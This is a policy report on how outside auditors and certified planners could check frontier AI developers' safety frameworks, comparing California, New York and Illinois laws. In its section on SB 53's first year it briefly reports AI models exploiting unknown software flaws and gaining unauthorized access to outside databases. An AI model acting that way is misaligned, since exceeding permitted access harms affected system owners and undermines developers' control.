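# Certified planners and third-party plan review as models for checking frontier AI safety frameworks

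## What does it mean for an outsider to check a company's own safety plan?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains how it assesses and limits the model's catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but three American states have since made it compulsory for the largest developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework begins on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

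Under each of these laws, the company writes its own framework and must then follow it. Someone still has to check whether the plan is good and whether the company follows it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 passed without that requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Illinois does require an annual audit. Other industries faced this problem before AI. Certified planners in Massachusetts sign factories' plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, and outside auditors examine shipping companies' safety management systems.

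### What a framework contains

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the California statute, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, must write a framework.

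The statute lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The central one is the threshold, a level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds, tests models against them, applies mitigations when a model comes close to one, and reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), how it responds to safety incidents, and which internal governance arrangements ensure that it follows these processes. Finally, the framework must cover the use of outside standards, the use of third parties to assess risks, updates to the framework, and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models.

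Most frameworks use "if-then" commitments, in which the company promises to apply given safeguards if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, tabulates each company's tiers. OpenAI had two. At "High", where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, the company required safeguards and security controls. At "Critical", where a model could open new routes, it would halt development until its safeguards reached a set standard. NVIDIA instead scored models from one to five, and the score determined who had to approve the risk assessment. These commitments have had some effect on conduct. In 2025, several developers applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

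### Why the law lets companies write their own plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, gave this type of law its name and sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and leave the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must study its hazards and write its own plan for dealing with them, and the law specifies what the plan must cover without prescribing the measures in it. American meat and poultry plants have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the points in production where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each, and decides in advance what to do when a reading exceeds the limit.

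Coglianese and Lazer argue that the approach makes most sense when government cannot easily measure the outcome it cares about and when firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed method to suit them. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer was careful, and a test procedure written into statute would soon be outdated.

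Regulators let the firm write the plan because it knows more than they do, but this gap in knowledge is also the main weakness of the arrangement. Coglianese and Lazer modelled the firm's choice in two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a net payoff M that it can only estimate beforehand, as E(M). Without penalties, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and acts on the plan if M turns out to be positive. The state can add an expected penalty P1 for not planning and an expected penalty P2 for planning and then not acting. The firm then plans if E(M) − C is greater than −P1, and acts if M is greater than −P2.

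Coglianese and Lazer's worked example shows how a duty to act can discourage a firm from planning. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so its expected benefit, E(M), is $100,000, and it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it, E(M) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. A law can still compel the firm to produce a plan, but it is much harder to compel a candid one. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms have reason to treat planning as a paper exercise, or to choose the measures that cost them least.

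Massachusetts avoids part of this difficulty because it requires factories to write toxics plans but not to carry them out. The frontier AI laws require developers both to write a safety framework and to follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer can therefore lower its risk of a penalty by committing to less in its framework.

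### The gap a checker might fill

Companies' frameworks were loosely worded even as voluntary documents. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so demanding criteria alone do not explain the low scores. The frameworks qualified important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

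Their scores measure the text of a plan, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. AI companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which they did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights.

Finding out what a company actually does requires information from inside it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out that the people who implement a framework know far more about it than everyone else, including their own board and most of their colleagues. SB 53 narrows this gap only in part. It forbids large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but enforcing that ban depends on someone learning that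 a statement is false. It also allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are reasonable grounds, but the redactions keep some of the most useful evidence from the public. An outside checker with access to that evidence could report a conclusion without publishing the evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no standardized external audits of this kind as of early 2026.

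### Three different jobs

People use "audit" for at least three jobs: plan review, compliance audit and model evaluation. To see how they differ, suppose a company writes in its framework, "We will test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will finish the test before release."

A plan review is a judgment on whether the plan meets the legal requirements and whether the company prepared it in good faith. If a clause promises a test before any new model is released, the reviewer can compare it with the statute and identify several problems. Unless the company has set a threshold elsewhere in the document, it is unclear which test result would stop a release. It is also unclear whether "new" includes an old model with substantial further training. And the statute covers extensive internal use, which may start well before release. The reviewer can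 raise all of these problems without access to a model, though judging good faith would also mean asking what analysis lies behind the clause. Even a complete plan prepared in good faith can fail what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, a harder task in which the reviewer decides whether a framework, and the way the company implements it, is good enough to contain the risks.

A compliance audit checks whether the company did what its plan and the law require. If the plan promises testing before every release, the auditor accepts that promise as written, asks for a list of every model released that year, and looks for a finished test dated before each release. If one set of results arrived two days after launch, the company broke its promise, even if the model was harmless. This check is reliable only if the list is complete. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks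 against a company's voluntary policies and "audit" for checks against legal obligations. Where a statute requires a developer to follow its framework, "audit" is the better word.

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do. Here the evaluator works with the model itself, perhaps by measuring how much it helps novices with laboratory tasks that resemble steps towards a weapon. The finding concerns the model and leaves open whether the company ran its own test. Such evaluations have practical value. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that testing by British and American government institutes before release turned up problems that developers then fixed. They also argue that model tests cannot stand in for a check on the company, because risk arises from its security, its decision-making and its internal use of models as well. (Their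 own term, "frontier AI auditing", is broad, and covers both the testing of systems and the checking of a company's claims.)

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. An outside laboratory that tests a model for biological misuse does this kind of assessment, but the test is not an audit of the developer's compliance.

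The jobs can also produce opposite results. A company can pass a compliance audit by running a weak test on schedule, and a company that skipped its test can release a harmless model. In meat inspection, inspectors did one of the first two jobs without the other. Federal inspectors were present at every plant, but Coglianese and Lazer, drawing on a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, found that they could judge only whether a plant was carrying out its plan. They lacked the expertise to judge the plan's design, and officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Canadian regulators, by contrast, approved each fish processor's plan before the processor could use it.

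### Credentials

A person who does any of this work may hold a credential, which is any formal proof of competence. Certification is a body's formal statement that a person has met its standard. Licensing is a government's permission to do work that is illegal without a license. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organization is competent to audit or certify others. Registration is entry on an official list, which may or may not require proof of competence.

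Legal labels do not always match these categories. Massachusetts calls its toxics planners "certified", but the certificate works rather like a licence because a factory's plan needs a certified planner's signature. New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement of their names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years. This registration is not evidence that a developer handles risk well.

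### Five questions about any checker

The same questions apply to a toxics planner, a ship auditor and an AI auditor.

1. Who is qualified? Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, organizations that test models, consultancies, specialist AI auditors, security auditors and law firms as candidates. An accountant may be good at tracing records and have no idea whether a biology test measures anything useful, which is one reason they also suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm.

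2. Who chooses and pays the checker? Often the company does. Coglianese and Lazer thought that private certifiers probably have an incentive to please their clients by being at least slightly more lax than government inspectors. They called this "another layer of agency problems": the regulator already depends on a firm whose interests differ from its own, and now depends on a certifier in the same position.

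3. What does the checker attest to? An attestation is the signed statement in which a checker reports what it found and on what basis. "This plan meets the legal criteria" is a much smaller claim than "this company followed its plan", and neither means "this model is safe". Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the distance between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor's mandate actually covers.

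4. Who sees the result? The possibilities run from nobody outside the company to the whole public, with regulators, boards and customers in between. Massachusetts treats factories' plans as proprietary. Secrecy has a practical case behind it, since a checker with deep access is itself a security risk; Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents traceable to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

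5. Who checks the checker? When a firm turns out to have broken the rules, the regulator has to ask whether the certifier should have caught it, and needs some means of acting on the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

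## What audit did SB 1047 require, and why did SB 53 drop it?

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026. California's legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its successor, SB 53, contained a milder audit requirement for about seven weeks in the summer of 2025, until amendments removed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said only that this and a dozen other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". It did not record who had objected to the audit or why.

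### The audit clause in SB 1047

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with costly modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of SB 53's framework. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) required the protocol to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. A promise that the company "may consider" a pause, like those Stelling and colleagues later found in published frameworks, would probably have failed this test.

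The audit covered much more than the protocol, because the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section of the bill that set out developers' duties. That section also required a developer to protect its model against theft and to be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

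Some of these duties would have been easy to audit, since an auditor could check whether a shutdown mechanism existed and whether the developer had a record of its tests. Other duties depended on "reasonable care", and an auditor would have had to judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough to check those duties. SB 1047 called all of this an audit of compliance, but judging safeguards comes close to what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review.

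The auditor's report had to assess the developer's steps to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. It also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report. Separately, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly statement of compliance and explain how they had verified compliance.

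The auditor could see unredacted material where the work required it. The developer then had to publish the report and send a copy to the attorney general, both redacted to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted report, but the public could not obtain it through a records request.

The bill had few safeguards for auditor independence. The developer would have chosen and hired its auditor. The audit had to be "independent" and in line with "best practices for auditors", but the bill defined neither term and set no qualifications for auditors. It left these matters to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue binding audit rules by January 1, 2027 and update them every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the rules, and its members could hold no financial interest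 in a company the board regulated.

The first audits could therefore have taken place up to a year before any rules existed, in a field with few established practices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed a later start, in 2028, when it amended an earlier version of SB 1047.

The bill barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. Fines ran from $50,000 for a first violation to $10 million for a group of related ones, but the penalty clause was carelessly drafted. It cited the paragraph on the developer's duty to publish, when it presumably meant the next one, which banned false statements, and it tied the $50,000 figure to a section about operators of computing clusters. An auditor who lied would still have been liable, because the fines also covered any intentional violation of the audit clause.

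### The veto

Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences, but he wanted regulation to be based on more evidence about how AI systems develop.

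The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 quotes Newsom's SB 1047 veto message at length, but none of the quoted passages concern audits. Because the veto rejected the whole bill, it is poor evidence of what Newsom thought about audits in particular.

### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

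The group wanted developers to disclose more but did not think disclosure would be enough. Tobacco companies had distorted public knowledge of smoking despite the available evidence, so the group concluded that someone independent had to validate an industry's claims. It added that even an honest AI developer can disclose only what it knows, and that developers alone do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. The group saw three advantages in outside assessors. Thousands of people were willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and they were independent and had more varied backgrounds than developers' own staff.

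These arguments fit model evaluation better than a compliance audit. Thousands of outsiders can look for flaws in a publicly available model, but no company would let thousands of people search its records, and an audit would gain little if one did. The group also distinguished true third parties from a developer's contractors. It wanted assessors with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, which would rule out an auditor the developer hires.

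Other passages support something closer to an audit. The group thought third-party verification could help companies show that they followed best practices, which might reduce their legal liability and reward the more careful ones. But it did not endorse a particular bill or settle who should pay the verifiers or what they should sign. People who commented on the draft report in March 2025 doubted that the field was ready. They cited the lack of evaluation standards, the immature science of measuring AI systems, and outsiders' difficulty getting access to models.

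### The audit in SB 53

SB 53 had no audit clause when it came before the committee in July 2025. The July 8 text required large developers to publish a protocol and describe how they used third parties to assess risks, but did not require them to use any. The committee's analysis identified this as a gap between the bill and the working group's report, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, agreed to add an annual audit.

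The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It acknowledged the concern, also raised by critics of other California bills, that there were too few qualified AI auditors. But it argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not. A legal duty to undergo audits would create demand for auditors, and a start date of January 1, 2030 would give the market four years to meet it.

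The new clause was much lighter than the one in SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as amended in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 |
| What the auditor checks against | All of the developer's duties under the main section of the bill | The developer's own protocol |
| Expertise required | None specified | At least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models |
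| Who receives the findings | The public and the attorney general, with redactions; the attorney general can ask for the full report | The developer keeps the report; the attorney general receives a high-level summary |
| State rules for audits | Binding rules, updated every year | None |
| Maximum fine for an auditor | $10 million for related violations | $10,000 per violation |

The auditor had to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol during the year and identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. Without the second duty, a company could have passed its audit by promising nothing definite. The auditor had no mandate to judge whether the protocol was adequate.

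It is hard to tell what either side thought of this clause, because the letters the committee printed in July responded to the July 8 text, which did not yet include the audit. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies praised SB 53 for carrying out four of the working group's recommendations, on published protocols, disclosure of test results, incident reporting and whistleblowers. They did not ask for an audit, which suggests the idea came from the committee.

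The opponents criticized the disclosure rules. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the rules would expose business strategies and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared the duty to describe cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. A confidential audit, which neither letter discussed, would partly answer this objection, because the auditor could inspect those practices without disclosing them.

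### The September amendments

The September 5 amendments deleted the audit clause. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks of using their own models internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead. The committee called the new enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047, and noted that the deleted audit fit the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

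The audit was no longer in the bill by the September 11 hearing, so the letters contain little about it. In the excerpts the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations welcomed the recent amendments and listed their remaining objections, including the quarterly reports on internal use and a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error. Anthropic, the only frontier developer listed as a supporter, did not mention audits. It wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, and contrasted this with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." That is a generous reading of the slogan, because someone else still has to verify what developers disclose.

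Anything more specific about the motive is inference. The shortage of auditors is the only practical objection on record, but it does not explain the deletion very well. The 2030 start date was already meant to address the shortage, and the legislature could have chosen a later date if four years seemed too short.

Legal exposure may have mattered more. The auditor's annual report would have listed each substantial departure from the developer's protocol, and SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. Companies would have had reason to oppose such a report even if good auditors were plentiful. No published letter makes this argument, though a trade association would have little to gain from making it openly.

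Governor Newsom's position may also have played a part. He had already vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, and Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes SB 53's success as shaped by that failure. Removing the audit requirement, which both bills had contained, was an obvious way to make the second one safer to sign. If Newsom did object to audits in 2025, the objection did not last. In September 2026 he signed two bills that set standards for third-party AI audits, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

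### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It kept the duty to publish a framework and follow it. It also still requires a large frontier developer releasing a new model to report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The July text would have required more detail, including how much access the evaluators had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on what they could publish.

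Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The September amendments narrowed the definition of an incident so that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. However, a stolen model could be used to cause harm long after the theft.

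Employees who work on critical safety risks can report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general without retaliation. Large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous channel for reporting internally. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors. The committee pointed out that without this protection, the law does not cover outside testers or auditors who report what they find.

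SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is low compared with SB 1047's penalties. SB 1047's largest penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but they started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or more than $10 million for a model that cost over $100 million to train. SB 1047 also let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted protocol on request. The committee's summary of SB 53 lists no such right, only that developers must keep the unredacted text for five years.

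Without an audit, the state will probably learn that a company has broken its framework only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the attorney general could enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group was arguing against adopting SB 53 nationally and had no enforcement record to draw on, but the prediction follows from the law's design. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers' reports on how they use their own models are hard to verify from outside. SB 53 does not directly require independent verification of these reports.

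### A year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, set out the choices California still faced in putting the law into practice, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

SB 53 gives nobody the routine job of comparing a developer's conduct with its framework, although the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and the attorney general can sue. Singer and colleagues therefore overstate the law's provision for verification when they describe it as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. They do call the law a critical first step, and argue that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that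 the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that in the year since the law passed, AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

Several contributors have close ties to the policy they are assessing. Singer helped write the working group's 2025 report. Cuéllar, who co-led the group, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

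### New York's RAISE Act

New York also considered requiring an audit. In July 2025, the California committee called independent audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53, but it cited an early print of the New York bill. Its September comparison of the two bills no longer mentioned audits. SB 53 had just lost its own audit requirement, so the omission suggests that New York's bill no longer had one either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and signed the amended final version the following March. Besides following their frameworks, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state confidential quarterly reports on the risks of using their models internally. Descriptions of the enacted law mention no audit. The maximum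 penalties also fell from the 2025 bill's $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

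## Which laws and agreements now call for outside auditors?

Illinois was the first American state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028. California enacted two laws about AI auditors that September, but neither requires developers to hire one. Virginia has commissioned a study of licensing. Six companies have promised in a White House accord to hire an auditor by the end of 2026. California legislators have since introduced a bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside AI companies. In Europe, a voluntary code asks developers to let outsiders test their models.

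### Illinois's annual audit

SB 315 stalled in the Illinois Senate in April 2025. Senators revived it in early May 2026 and passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

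Much of the Illinois law follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including the definition of a large frontier developer and the ten subjects a framework must cover. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the new audit requirement a significant obligation "with no analog in California or New York law".

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Illinois's duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that week could say little about whether the developer had followed one. The auditor would have more to examine on the other duties the audit covers, such as publishing a report with each new model, which apply from January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. The statute sets no deadline for finishing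 an audit. A developer must retain an auditor each year and publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, so the first reports may appear in late 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest a trial audit before the duty begins.

#### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, limits the audit to one section. That section requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. It also requires a public report with each new model and, normally every three months, a summary to the state of the risks from internal use. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

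Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act, but the act's text is narrower. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, which the framework must include, but would not have to check whether a report reached the state on time. The drafters may have intended a broader audit, since their clause on federal laws that could stand in for the Illinois one requires those laws to provide for audits of incident reporting as well.

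Illinois's SB 315 requires two of the three jobs that people call auditing: a compliance audit and a light plan review. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, so the auditor can report that a subject is missing. But the law sets no minimum standard for the developer's approach or safeguards, whereas SB 1047 would have required auditors to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. SB 315 also does not require the auditor to test a model.

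Unlike the July 2025 version of SB 53, the statute does not require the auditor to identify commitments that are too unclear to check. A conscientious auditor could do so anyway, but a developer with a vague framework could still get a clean report.

#### Who may audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This requirement applies to the firm and does not expressly require such an expert to work on the audit itself, although a firm that sent only accountants would have trouble showing that it was competent.

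Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have developed standards over decades. Frontier AI had no standardized external audits as of early 2026, so the first auditors will have to adapt general standards or use whatever the AI field has produced by then.

SB 315 does not require auditors to hold a license, register with the state or get its approval. It also does not direct a state agency to write audit rules, unlike SB 1047, which would have. The developer initially decides whether a firm is competent.

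The developer chooses and pays the auditor, within two limits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The first rule plainly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The statute does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule also excludes a firm that earns large fees from the developer for other work. The statute does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or require an auditor's staff to wait before taking jobs at the company they audited.

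#### Access and the report

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the act. For security, they may require the auditor to read documents on the premises and may restrict copying, removing material and taking notes. These precautions make sense when the documents describe how a company guards its model weights, but they also make it harder for the auditor to show later how it reached a conclusion.

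The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations. It must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework have real authority. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

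Suppose again that a company promised to finish its biological weapons test before every release, and that one set of results arrived two days after launch. The auditor would first have to decide whether this was a material deviation, a term the act does not define. If it was, the report would have to describe it and the company's reasons, though the auditor could still conclude that the company had substantially complied overall. Even then, the company could face a penalty, because the act separately punishes companies that do not follow their own frameworks. The company therefore has a direct interest in how the auditor classifies a late test.

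#### Who sees the report, and who checks the auditor

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer may redact on much the same grounds as under SB 53, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those grounds allow.

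State officials may not see much more of the report than the public does. The act gives them access to it on request, but "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to hold some. SB 1047 was clearer, because it let the attorney general request the full report. In Illinois, the developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist if there is a lawsuit.

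Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur a penalty by skipping the audit, publishing a deficient document, making a false statement about its compliance or breaking its own framework.

All of these penalties fall on the developer. SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would both have fined auditors, but SB 315 has no penalty for an auditor who certifies something false. If a developer hired an unqualified or financially entangled firm, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the independent audit the law requires. That would give the state some indirect control over auditors, but only after a bad audit was discovered. From 2029, the emergency management agency must also report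 every year and can recommend changes to the act, which could include tighter rules.

A developer may eventually be able to satisfy SB 315 by following a federal law instead. Illinois can designate a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, so one that required only published frameworks would not qualify. This condition would not preserve Illinois's audit requirement if Congress overrode state AI laws altogether.

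### California's registry of AI auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but leaves the decision to have an audit to the developer or to other laws. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This scope is much wider than frontier safety. It would include a voluntary check of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework, as well as audits of ordinary AI systems under other California laws.

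The state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, no one may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An earlier version of the bill would have started in 2027.

Auditors must register before doing this work. They give their contact details, the California laws they audit under, any relevant certifications, and a description of their services in no more than 500 words. They must also file their standard operating procedure, with the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registration requires no proof of competence, such as an examination or certification.

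Once a registered auditor starts an audit, the audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the job and follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. The agency can add rules on competence and independence, so it could make the registry more like a licensing system without a new statute.

AB 1405 defines independence in more detail than Illinois does. It prohibits any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, though a reasonable audit fee alone does not count. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's testing process could not later audit that process. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who in the previous 12 months worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

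It is easier for an auditor to join the company than for company staff to become its auditors. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but they may afterward. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company that ordered it. The report must set out the scope, the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed any internal safety protocols within the scope of the audit. It must also disclose the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. SB 315 requires the auditor to describe its method and the information it reviewed, but does not explicitly require it to say what was missing. A reader who knows that the auditor never saw the security logs can give less weight to its opinion on security. But AB 1405 does not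 require the company to publish the report or send it to the state, so people outside the company may never see it.

The auditor must keep the documentation behind its findings for at least ten years. This could be difficult for a firm that audits one developer under both states' laws, because Illinois lets the developer restrict copying and retaining material. The firm and the developer would have to agree on who stores the evidence and how the firm can access it later.

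AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. Their reports also meet its content requirements if they follow those standards and address the required subject matter. The agency can investigate other registered auditors, remove them from the registry after giving them a chance to respond, and refer them to the attorney general. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

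Members of the public will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The act sets no fine of its own. Removal from the registry would be a serious penalty for a firm whose business is auditing under California law, since the firm could no longer sell those audits, but it would matter less to a large consultancy with many other lines of work.

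### California's independent verification organizations

SB 813 covers a more selective status, the independent verification organization, which is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish the application requirements, the designation criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation by January 1, 2028. The law sets no deadline for designating the first organization.

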